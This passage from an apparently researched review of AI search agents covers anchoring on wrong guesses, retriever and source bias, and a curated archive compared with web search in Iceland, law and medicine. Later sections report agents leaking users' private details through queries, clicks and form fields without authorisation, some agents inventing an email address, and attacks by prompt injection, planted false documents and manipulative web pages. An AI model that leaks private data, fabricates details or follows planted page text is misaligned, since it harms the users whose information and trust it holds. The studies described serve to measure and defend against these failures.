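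In the second experiment, agents began with a record of ten earlier steps along a false trail, while a control group began with an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next eventually switched to the productive trail every time when it had no record, 87% of the time after the irrelevant record, and only 23.5% of the time after the false trail. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often after the false trail than after the irrelevant record, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no effect. Whether the record described the work as the agent's own or someone else's made no detectable difference.

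These histories were artificial. In a looser version, Xiao and Yu rigged the first five searches so that the agent reached the dead end through its own searches. Many agents stopped before a sixth search. Among those that continued, between 49% and 99% switched, depending on the model. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) proposes isolating agents from the part of their context that contains their own past actions, to keep those actions from biasing them.

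The third experiment is closest to a guess from memory. The user named a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. Xiao and Yu recorded whether counter-evidence (a document supporting the correct answer) appeared in the results, and whether the agent opened it. They also tested an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis. All figures below are in percentage points.

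| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion | Fall in trials where counter-evidence appeared | Fall in trials where the agent opened it | Change in opening with the instruction | Change in accuracy with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | +39.5 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | +22.5 | +23.0 |
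| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | +7.0 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. The two GPT models lost accuracy mainly because their searches stopped returning counter-evidence. Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, up from 14% without a suggestion, so the keyword tool returned documents containing that name. Qwen3-Next still received most of the counter-evidence but often did not open it. MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 usually opened it and still gave more wrong answers.

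These differences explain why reading more counter-evidence did not reliably help. Each collection had three firsthand records from the time that supported the correct answer and three later records that supported the wrong one, so an agent that opened a counter-document still had to decide which kind of record to trust. The instruction helped the GPT models find counter-documents they had been missing. GLM-5 opened them about as often as before but became much more accurate, so the instruction probably changed how it weighed them. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of them and did worse.

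A user's suggestion differs from a memory because a model may follow it out of deference. When Xiao and Yu asked the models to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's gain was statistically clear. But the worlds were invented, so the models could not hold their hypotheses with the confidence of something learned in training. The experiment shows that a wrong starting point can steer a search, but it does not measure how often a model's own memory does so.

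### Retrievers that look for the answer they know

Fixed pipelines have a related problem, because the neural network that ranks passages has also learned facts in training. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested whether eight embedding retrievers favour passages that name an answer the network already associates with the question.

For each question, they measured this association by having the network complete a sentence such as "Mukul Roy is a citizen of" and comparing two possible endings:

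$$x = \log p(o^{+} \mid u) - \log p(o^{-} \mid u)$$

Here u is the unfinished sentence, o⁺ is the standard answer (India) and o⁻ is an alternative of the same kind (Bulgaria). A larger x means the network gives India a higher probability relative to Bulgaria. If it gives India a probability of 0.5 and Bulgaria 0.005, x is log 100, or about 4.6.

They then gave each retriever a question about Roy's citizenship and two passages, one stating that he is a citizen of India and the other that he is a citizen of Bulgaria. Both passages address the question, so a retriever unaffected by the answer would rank each one higher about half the time. The eight retrievers ranked the passage with the expected answer higher in 62.5 to 94.6% of cases, and the preference grew with x.

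A harder test compared the citizenship passage about Bulgaria with a passage stating that Roy died in India. Only the Bulgarian passage is about citizenship, so the other should never rank higher. It did in 36.6% of cases for DPR, an early embedding retriever, and in 65.0% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. These rates come from short template sentences and only from cases where the network favoured the standard answer, so they don't predict how often a real search goes wrong. But the retrievers also favoured answers that matched their stored knowledge in a separate test where all the compared answers were valid.

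A retriever's bias toward answers it learned in training makes it harder for an owner to correct a collection. If a company adds a document with a new fact but leaves the old document in the index, the retriever may rank the old document higher because it matches what the retriever learned. Deleting the old document solves that problem. BM25 doesn't have this bias because it only counts and weights words.

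When an agent uses an embedding retriever, both the model's guess and the retriever's learned biases can affect the search results. Liu and Zhu's agents and those in the evidence-removal test searched with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so the model's guess may have influenced the query and the retriever's biases may then have influenced the ranking. Neither study separates the two effects.

### Preference for familiar sources

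A model can also favour a result because of the website it comes from. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 agents 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and scientific papers. The researchers compared results that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others for each type of request, and their preferences were largely the same. Every model favoured Walmart, for example, while only two favoured Target.

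The agent's preference for certain sites often outweighed the user's requirements. Song and colleagues compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

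The gap between 68% and 2% may partly reflect other differences between the items, such as better descriptions on the preferred sites. To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues kept each item's title and text and changed only the displayed source. Items did better under the preferred name for every model in every domain. The increase ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 4 Scout on accommodation to 64.7 points for Llama 4 Maverick on shopping, though a few of the smaller increases could be due to chance.

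Training can create such a preference. Three small models learned from examples in which an invented shop supplied the better product 80% of the time. When two products were equally good, the models then chose that shop in 70 to 75% of cases, up from about half before training.

Missing information also contributes to models' preference for certain sources. Some agents justified choosing a preferred shop by reasoning that it usually has low prices, although the result gave no price. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 2.8 to 28.3 points. Telling the models that the source had nothing to do with price barely changed their choices.

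A site's reputation can be useful evidence when nothing better is available, but it becomes a problem when it outweighs information about the item itself. An owner who makes two sites searchable can't assume a model will treat their contents equally.

### When guessing is good search

The main reply to these worries is that skilled searchers guess all the time. A doctor who suspects a particular disease looks it up, which is usually faster than searching for a list of symptoms. Xiao and Yu found that correct suggestions from the user raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, which supports this reply. GPT-5.6 Luna gained the most from a correct suggestion (30.5 points) and lost the most from a wrong one (43.5 points), so suggestions would improve its average accuracy on these tasks only if more than about 59% of them were right.

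*Explore Before Committing* offers evidence that guesses help when the agent is also willing to abandon them. It measures two habits in failed and successful BrowseComp runs. The first is the share of queries that investigate a specific candidate, such as a named person or event. The second is how often the agent changes direction:

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{T - 1}{N}$$

N is the number of queries, and T is the number of blocks of consecutive queries in the same direction. An agent that sends ten queries in four such blocks has a switch rate of 0.3.

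Agents were most successful when they both pursued specific candidates and switched often. They succeeded only 25% of the time when they pursued specific candidates but rarely switched, and 26% when they switched often without specific candidates. These are correlations, and easier questions may let an agent form good candidates and rule them out quickly.

The study then introduced a system that makes up to five guesses, investigates each in a separate search and compares the evidence before choosing. On a small set of BrowseComp questions, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%. Running the ordinary agent five times and keeping its most confident answer gave 58.3%, so most of the gain may come from making several attempts. However, with another model, Kimi K2.5, the new system used about 35% fewer tool calls than five full runs.

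Accuracy alone can't show whether memory is steering an agent well. Suppose that a model's first guess is right on a share g of questions, that searching makes it abandon a right guess with probability s, and that searching corrects a wrong guess with probability c. Its final accuracy is then

$$g(1-s) + (1-g)\,c$$

An agent with g = 0.5, s = 0.1 and c = 0.3 scores 60%, as does one with g = 0.2, s = 0.1 and c = 0.525. The second agent is much better at finding what it doesn't already know, so it is the better choice for an owner whose documents contain private or recent facts.

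Researchers could estimate these quantities by recording each model's guess before its first search and comparing it with the final answer. They could also change the documents so that the remembered answer is false, much as Lewis and colleagues did with their two copies of Wikipedia, and count how often the agent finds the new answer. If the guess steers the search usefully, the agent would find the relevant documents and abandon the guess when they contradict it, whereas if the steering is harmful, the agent would keep searching for the old answer or explain the contradiction away.

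The evidence-removal test would be more informative if both conditions used the same instructions and the scoring separated refusals from wrong answers. Frequent refusals would mean that agents decline to answer when evidence is missing, as most owners would want. If most of the failures were wrong answers, the misleading documents left in the collection would be the more likely cause.

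## A curated collection compared with the open web

In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) at the University of Iceland compared two ways of running Evrópuvefurinn, a university service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. They tested how often a model declines to answer when its collection lacks the material, and what it cites when it can search the web instead. The service is state-funded but editorially independent. The university was preparing to relaunch it before a referendum, scheduled for 29 August 2026, on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU.

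### The Icelandic trial

In archive mode, a fixed pipeline used embedding search to find the closest matches among about 670 articles and passed them to one of Google's Gemini models. Experts wrote the articles between 2011 and 2013, and editors approved them. In web mode, a Gemini model wrote its own queries and chose which pages to cite. Its prompt included instructions to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites, along with a list of preferred sites, though the same team found in a separate experiment that the list had little effect.

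The service was not yet public, so the researchers had no questions from real users to test it with. They took passages from esbvaktin.is, a fact-checking site that follows the referendum debate, and had Gemini 3 Pro write questions from them. Each mode answered all 287 questions.

Five paid reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, checked 449 of the 574 answers. Some answers had more than one reviewer, so there were 551 evaluations. The reviewers judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and could separately flag any cited source as unfit.

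Archive mode addressed the question in 48.5% of its evaluations and web mode in 91.5%. Reviewers checked 179 questions in both modes. Web mode alone answered 82 of these, and archive mode alone answered 8.

Web mode did worse on sources. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they checked (65 of 187), compared with 6% of the archive answers (16 of 262). Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The web answers cited 5.8 sources on average, and reviewers flagged about 10% of those citations. The share of web answers flagged is much higher than 10% partly because one flagged source was enough for an answer to count.

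An answer could be true even if reviewers flagged a page it cited. They objected most often to partisan outlets (17 comments), opinion pieces (16) and secondary reports used where a primary source existed (15). One reviewer flagged a page cited as evidence for a fact but accepted the same page elsewhere as evidence of what people were saying in the debate. The flagged pages were mostly ordinary weak sources, not pages planted to mislead a model.

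Flags also can't show which good sources are missing. None of web mode's 287 answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source.

### When the archive had no answer

In archive mode, 87% of the answers that failed to address the question contained a stock sentence saying that Evrópuvefurinn's articles did not have enough information. Only about 1% of web answers contained a similar sentence. The prompts may explain part of this difference, because only the archive prompt told the model to say when its articles were insufficient.

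The stock sentence appeared in 70% of all archive answers, more than the share that failed. By a rough calculation, about half of the archive answers that addressed the question also contained it, so the model often gave what it had and noted that the rest was missing. Only about 7% of archive evaluations failed without the sentence, close to the 8.5% of web evaluations that failed. Almost all of the gap in coverage therefore comes from questions that the model openly declined to answer.

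Reviewers often marked these refusals down on other criteria too. Judging by the published percentages, reviewers rated only just over half of the failed archive answers as factually accurate, although a correct statement that the archive lacks material contains no factual error. Einarsson and colleagues therefore compared the modes again, using only evaluations where the answer addressed the question (159 for the archive and 204 for the web).

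| Criterion | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, answered only | Web, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 71% | 81% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85% | 79% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52% | 67% | 87% | 72% |

On answered questions, the remaining difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The archive also led on source relevance, 78% to 65%, but the modes did not differ on this criterion across all evaluations.

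The second comparison may favor the archive because it leaves out the questions that archive mode could not answer, and some of those may have been hard for web mode too. A fairer test would use only the questions that both modes answered, of which there were at most 89.

### Why fluent answers gave no warning

An institution may not be able to rely on editors to notice weak sources just by reading the answers. Einarsson and colleagues compared web answers that had a flagged source with those that had none. Reviewers found that 73% of the flagged group read well in Icelandic, compared with 83% of the others, and that 84% were free of invented content, compared with 92%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

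The likely reason is that the quality of the prose comes from the model and does not reflect the quality of the evidence on the page. A model can summarise an opinion column as smoothly as a government report, and the search has already selected pages on the right topic. In five comments, reviewers complained that a cited page was visibly badly presented. Someone reading only the answer would not see this, because the model had rewritten the content in its own style.

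A weak connection is still possible, since the flagged answers scored somewhat lower on all of these measures and the sample was small. Reviewers also considered only 47% of the flagged answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the others. But they had examined the sources in the same sitting, so they weren't judging the prose alone.

### How far the comparison holds

The flag rates of 6% and 35% are not directly comparable. Reviewers could flag an archive article only as outdated and a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, so they could not flag an irrelevant archive article. The relevance criterion, which was the same for both modes, shows a gap of 13 percentage points on answered questions, compared with 29 points for flags.

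Reviewers also knew which mode had produced each answer, because they had to see the sources to judge them. They may already have trusted the university's own articles. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers with a background in EU affairs could seem pro-EU, but the reviewers also flagged an article by the European Movement, which campaigns for European integration. A national survey supports many of the reviewers' judgments, because the public rated the most-flagged outlets among the least politically independent.

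Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer. Reviewers of those answers agreed 66% of the time about whether the answer addressed the question. Random disagreement would tend to shrink a difference between the modes, so it can't explain the 43-point gap in coverage. The source flags are less reliable, because two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers. The 35% is best read as the share of web answers in which at least one reviewer objected to a source.

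The coverage gap is specific to this archive and these questions. Nobody had updated the articles since 2013, while the questions came from the 2026 debate. Web mode also had an advantage because it could search esbvaktin.is, the site that supplied the passages behind the questions. It cited that site 84 times, more than any other source. A maintained archive would surely have covered more questions, but the trial can't show how many.

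The trial also gave the model control of its queries and access to the open web at the same time. A model writing its own queries might have found articles in the archive that the pipeline missed. The agent in the Taiwanese study had no clear advantage over a fixed pipeline, which suggests that the Icelandic pipeline failed more often because articles were absent from the archive than because its searches missed them, though the Taiwanese pipeline was a stronger baseline. Testing an agent on the Icelandic archive and a fixed query on the web would separate the two effects.

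### The same pattern in law

The closest match to the Icelandic result comes from American law. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gave 200 research questions from law firms to ChatGPT, which searched the open web, and to three products that draw on legal databases. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal products averaged 80% accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher on the quality of their sources. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that required the most recent guidance.

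The legal products sometimes declined to answer because they could not find the right documents. ChatGPT reported the same problem on eight questions but still answered from what it had learned in training, and some of these answers earned partial credit. That credit is reasonable, but the answers lack the sources a lawyer may need to cite.

The study covers only vendors that agreed to take part. Vals AI let them withdraw before publication, and LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the legal research company vLex did so. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. The products differ in their models as well as their collections, so the comparison doesn't show that the databases alone account for the better sources.

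### Mixed results in medicine

A neurology study comes closer to isolating the effect of searching the open web. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested three Perplexity models on 130 questions. Each model searched the open web in one condition and only two websites, the American Academy of Neurology's and its journals', in the other. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which condition had produced them.

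The smaller collection raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 78% for the weakest model, from 80% to 88% for the next and from 81% to 89% for the strongest. In Iceland, by contrast, the curated collection had no clear lead in accuracy even on the questions it answered. The results probably differ because the neurologists wrote their questions from the academy's own guidelines, so the two websites almost certainly contained the answers. The test therefore measured the benefit of removing weaker sources but not the harm of missing material. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge the link between the questions and the sources, and suggest repeating the test with searches limited to European guidelines.

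Weak sources also hurt the better models less. When the weakest model cited a nonprofessional source, such as a blog or news site, its odds of a higher grade fell by half. Citing such sources had no significant effect on the strongest model's grades. These models date from March 2025, and newer ones may handle mixed sources better.

Curation alone does not ensure good answers. OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors with its own index of medical literature, answered 82% of the same questions correctly. In *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) later tested Prof. Valmed, a chatbot with a large curated database and European certification as a medical device. It answered 76% correctly, significantly worse than Perplexity's strongest model limited to the two websites. Prof. Valmed may have scored lower because it runs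 on an older model. Still, its large vetted database gave no clear advantage over two websites that suited the questions.

Broader comparisons of medical products contradict each other. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that general models did better than specialised ones. In the *Nature Medicine* version, OpenEvidence scored 62.6% on realistic healthcare conversations and GPT scored 88.0%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), adds that the clinical tools did about as well as Google's AI Overview on real clinical queries. One reviewer wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026)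 that the first version's design had fundamental flaws.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence and three general models with web search, without naming the systems. The main measure was

$$\frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

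A score of zero means that physicians preferred a system as often as they preferred its rivals. OpenEvidence scored 24.7% on accuracy and 38.8% on source quality, where it had its largest lead.

The result for sources is weaker than it looks. In the main analysis, physicians saw the answers without citations, so they had to judge the sources from whatever the text mentioned. Results were similar in a second group that did see the citations. OpenEvidence also ran the survey and supplied the questions, which came from its own users. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the survey. OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell to 14.1% on questions from HealthBench, an independent test.

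Feng and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of the *Nature Medicine* study because that study took its real-world questions from a hospital's ChatGPT system. Doctors may ask different tools different kinds of questions. Neither study isolates the effect of the curated collection, because the products also differ in their models and instructions. The journalist Simon Spichak, writing about the dispute, points to a lack of independent evaluations and of evidence on whether any of these tools improve patients' outcomes.

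Web search can also be worse than no search. On difficult multi-hop questions, *QuCo-RAG* (2025) found that GPT models with a web search tool scored substantially lower than the same models without retrieval. It attributes the lower scores to noisy results and to search abilities not designed for such questions.

### Is it better to decline?

Einarsson and colleagues consider the archive's refusals close to ideal for a public service. A citizen who learns that the archive has no answer can look elsewhere, while one who gets a confident answer from a partisan page may not realise there is a problem. They would remedy low coverage by expanding and maintaining the archive, not by letting the model answer without it.

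The British government has made a similar choice for GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers only from guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) argues that a partial answer or none is better than a misleading one. When the assistant can't find a complete answer, it gives a partial one that directs people to the most relevant guidance. *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), also from the Government Digital Service, reports that the assistant handled more than 15,000 questions in the weeks after its quiet release in March 2026.

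The argument against refusal is that people still need an answer. If the Icelandic service turned someone away, that person could ask a general chat assistant, which would search the same open web without the university's oversight. The refusal would then protect the university's reputation but not the citizen. This concern is serious when a service declines roughly half the questions about an upcoming vote.

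Refusals are also less predictable than they seem, because missing material is only one possible cause. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the tool sometimes failed to answer because of how a user had phrased a question. Its developers then had it ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of questions within its scope. Prof. Valmed refused three neurology questions, all about diagnosing brain death, which Kirschner and colleagues think may be a deliberate safety restriction. Tay reported in *Aaron Tay's Musings about Librarianship* (2025) that content filters were blocking controversial topics in library search tools. A reader who gets a refusal without an explanation can't tell whether the material is missing, the search failed or a filter intervened.

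A closed collection also does not guarantee that a system will refuse to answer when it should. GOV.UK Chat uses general guidance but not the tax authority's internal manuals. The magazine Tax Adviser warns that the chatbot's answers can therefore look authoritative without fully reflecting the tax rules. An earlier neurology study, *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki, 2025), found that retrieval made answers more accurate but that systems with it still gave some potentially harmful ones.

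Whether refusal is the better policy depends on how much harm a weakly sourced answer does. Suppose that a well-sourced answer is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0 and an answer with a flagged source is worth v, which is negative if the answer does harm. With the Icelandic rates, and counting every archive answer as well sourced, the average value per question is

$$\text{archive: } 0.485 \qquad\qquad \text{web: } 0.915\,(0.65 + 0.35\,v)$$

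The web is the better choice unless v is below about −0.34, meaning that a weakly sourced answer does at least a third as much harm as a good answer does good. That seems unlikely for most everyday questions, but it is plausible for a public body before a referendum. If the archive could answer 88% of questions, the rate reported for GOV.UK Chat within its scope, it would be the better choice whenever v was below about 0.89, even if weakly sourced answers were only a little less useful than good ones.

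Refusals can help an owner reach that level of coverage. Most of the Icelandic refusals contain a recognisable sentence, so the service could search its logs for that sentence, see which questions the archive doesn't cover and commission the missing articles. Web mode wouldn't produce such a list for the editors, because it nearly always finds something to cite.

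## What open search lets in and what it gives away

Reviewers of the Icelandic service objected mostly to ordinary weak sources, such as opinion columns and partisan outlets. An open search can also return pages that someone published to change the answer. The agent also sends queries to a search provider and page requests to the websites it opens, and both can reveal details from the user's messages or private files.

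### False claims, promotion and hidden instructions

Anyone who can publish a page can try to influence an assistant that searches the web. Some pages contain false content, such as an invented study. Others contain promotion written for assistants to pick up, such as a company's list of the best accounting software with its own product at the top. A page can also contain a prompt injection, which is text written to look like instructions to the model.

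Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and the text of a webpage in the same context, so it can mistake a sentence on the page for a command. An agent that can only search and write may give a distorted answer, but one that can also read files or use online accounts may do more harm. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which text on webpages caused agents to retrieve secrets or use services without authorisation.

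A filter that looks for commands may stop some prompt injections, but it won't detect a false claim in an otherwise normal article. To catch one, the system has to judge whether the claim is true or whether the source is reliable.

### One journalist's hot dog page

In 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking the best hot dog eaters among technology reporters. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that he had invented. He said in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. According to the headline of his own account, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the hack took 20 minutes.

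Germain also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's summary described two of them as real.

These topics suited the test because almost nobody else had written about them. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published a page naming herself the champion, but the assistant she tried to fool still named Germain. He thinks his claim had the advantage because a BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it by then. The BBC article said the claim was false, so exposing the trick may have strengthened the claim.

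Germain's test is an anecdote and gives no failure rate, but companies have a commercial reason to do the same thing. He told Scientific American about a study of requests for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. He also found assistants repeating health information from a fake study a company had put online. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

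### A propaganda network and gaps in coverage

A much larger attempt to influence assistants may come from Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 48.2% of the answers identified the claims as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

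Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was deliberately feeding falsehoods to AI systems. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) proposed data voids as a different explanation. These are topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. They argued that the network's sites should appear in answers to many kinds of question if it had influenced chatbots broadly, but mainly in answers about obscure claims if data voids were responsible.

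Researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Specific claims taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
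| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Copilot produced almost all the Pravda citations, while Gemini supported false claims most often, so citing the network and supporting false claims seem largely separate problems. But answers that didn't endorse a claim could still lend the network credibility. About a third of the other 30 answers with Pravda links presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

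Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, for not publishing all of them, and for mixing claims that the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with the breakdown in The Decoder, which lists debunked claims separately. Their own study is small and used English prompts submitted on a single day in April 2025.

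The table is good evidence that the network's sites appear where other coverage is scarce, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. Someone who wants to influence an assistant can choose a topic that nobody covers, or invent one, as Germain did. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids. For most users the risk is still low, because few people ask about such obscure claims.

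### Planted documents in research reports

A deep-research system makes many searches, so a false page found early can influence what it looks for next. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 25 questions with GPT Researcher, an open-source deep-research system. For each search, they added documents supporting a false account to the web results. The planted documents had to outrank real pages to reach the model that wrote the report.

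The researchers extracted 30 claims from each report and calculated the share that matched the planted documents, giving more weight to claims that they expected to influence readers more:

$$\frac{\sum_{c} m_c\, w_c}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

Here m_c is 1 if claim c matches a claim in a planted document and 0 otherwise. The weight w_c runs from 4 for a fact a reader could check to 8 for a statement that frames the whole topic. If a report made one claim of each kind and only the framing claim matched, the score would be 8/12, or 67%.

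With five planted documents, the average score was 26.4%. It was highest for questions about future trends (35.1%) and lowest for comparisons of methods (14.2%), where the structure of the report leaves less room for a new interpretation.

Pan and colleagues then separated the effects of the research plan and the evidence. They took the sub-question lists from runs with one or five planted documents and reran each list with either one or five documents available.

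| Source of the sub-questions | One planted document available | Five planted documents available |
|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Planted documents made no difference when the agent's sub-questions didn't lead to them. Most of the harm came from the documents changing what the agent investigated. A fixed pipeline doesn't have this weakness, because the passages it retrieves can't change its next query.

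The scores probably overstate the danger on the real web. The simulation left out website reputation, website age and spam filters, so Pan and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound. The score also counts any match with a planted document, which could include a true background statement.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, used a stricter measure, counting a report only if it endorsed a particular false conclusion. They tested two open-source research systems, each with three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research on tasks from a set of 100. Adding one misleading document raised the average share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion from zero to 54.7%.

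Zhu and colleagues found that adding more documents had little effect, while Pan and colleagues needed several to influence a report. This is probably because Zhu and colleagues placed their documents directly among the results, whereas those in *FORGE* had to displace real pages. Once a misleading document was in the results, its rank barely mattered. Adoption was 66.2% for documents near the top and 64.5% for those near the bottom.

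Zhu and colleagues kept a false document only if five models with search tools had each checked it and judged it misleading. Some of the same models then accepted the documents' false conclusions when used as research agents. An owner therefore can't assume that a model that can check a source will do so while writing a report.

### What a series of queries reveals

When a fixed procedure forwards the user's question to a web search engine, only the words of that question leave the system. An agent that writes its own queries can add anything it has read, including private files. Agents are good at multi-hop questions because they can use one result in the next query, but the same ability creates a privacy risk.

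Gurung, Gella and colleagues measured this risk in *MosaicLeaks* (2026). They built 1,001 chains of questions, most of which required an agent to alternate between a fictional company's internal documents and a collection of webpages. They gave a second model only the web queries, which an observer such as a search provider could see, and tested whether it could infer what the internal documents contained.

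In one example, an agent sends two queries about how much online traffic grew in 2020 at a company called Lee's Market. Its third query is about a different subject and contains the figure 15%. None of the queries gives the traffic growth rate, but an observer who sees all three can guess that the agent found the rate in a private file and that it was 15%.

The observer at least partly recovered private information in 9.7% of runs for Gemma4-31B-IT, the lowest rate among six models, and in 42.9% for GPT-OSS-20B, the highest. These figures include cases in which the researchers gave the observer the private question and asked for the answer. When the observer had to state a private fact without being given a question, it was fully correct in 2.3% to 14.6% of runs.

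Training a small Qwen model for accuracy alone raised the share of chains it answered completely from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised leakage from 34.0% to 51.8%. The trained model sent about twice as many web queries, which gave the observer more information.

The rates don't predict how often an ordinary business search leaks. Gurung and colleagues selected questions that encouraged the agent to put private facts in its queries, and their observer saw every query in order. A real search provider may see that much, but it also has to separate one task's queries from those of many other users.

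Even an observer who can't read the queries can learn something from the websites an agent visits. Jeong and colleagues found that research agents contacted 70 to 140 domains for each request. They recovered over 73% of the content of users' prompts, by their own measure of similarity, using only the domains and the timing of the visits. An internet provider could do this even if the model ran on the user's own computer. The attack assumes that no VPN or similar protection hides the domains.

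Websites can also learn about a user from what an agent clicks. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, gave shopping agents requests mixed with irrelevant personal details and ran them 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay, with nobody trying to trick them. The agents revealed such details about five times as often through clicks, scrolling and other navigation as through typed text. For example, an agent looking for glucose test strips might open a product labelled "Divorce Party" without ever typing that the user is divorced.

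### GapLeak and missing form fields

An agent may disclose even more when a website asks for information that the user left out. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with web forms rather than search queries. The user gave the agent a short summary for a job application, product return, travel booking or medical form. The form required one detail missing from the summary but available elsewhere, such as in the user's account or private files. It also encouraged the agent to fill in optional fields, but contained no hidden instructions.

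The researchers tested three agent frameworks with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using invented people and websites they ran themselves. They report an average unauthorised disclosure of about 37%, which combines two averages from completed tasks and is not the share of tasks in which information leaked. Agents scored 36.2% on a scale measuring the amount and sensitivity of the unauthorised information they submitted about the user. They also disclosed 38.6% of the available details about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions.

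Cheong and colleagues identify the missing field as the main cause. In the product-return task, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% on the user-information scale when the summary was complete and 58.1% when a field was missing. But the effect varied. Three models invented an email address for the job application instead of looking for the real one, and several disclosed more in the travel task when nothing was missing.

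The wording of the form also had a large effect. In another product-return test, where the agent had the full task materials, a form that encouraged extra information raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 2.6% to 91.9%. With a complete summary and a neutral form, agents completed 83.3% of tasks and disclosed nothing unauthorised.

### Who can plant a document in a closed collection

A closed collection does not make a model better at resisting false documents. When Pan and colleagues planted documents in the agent's document store, two or three were enough for a high score because they had less competition. With five, the average across the study's topic categories was 28.0%, slightly higher than the 26.4% for the web.

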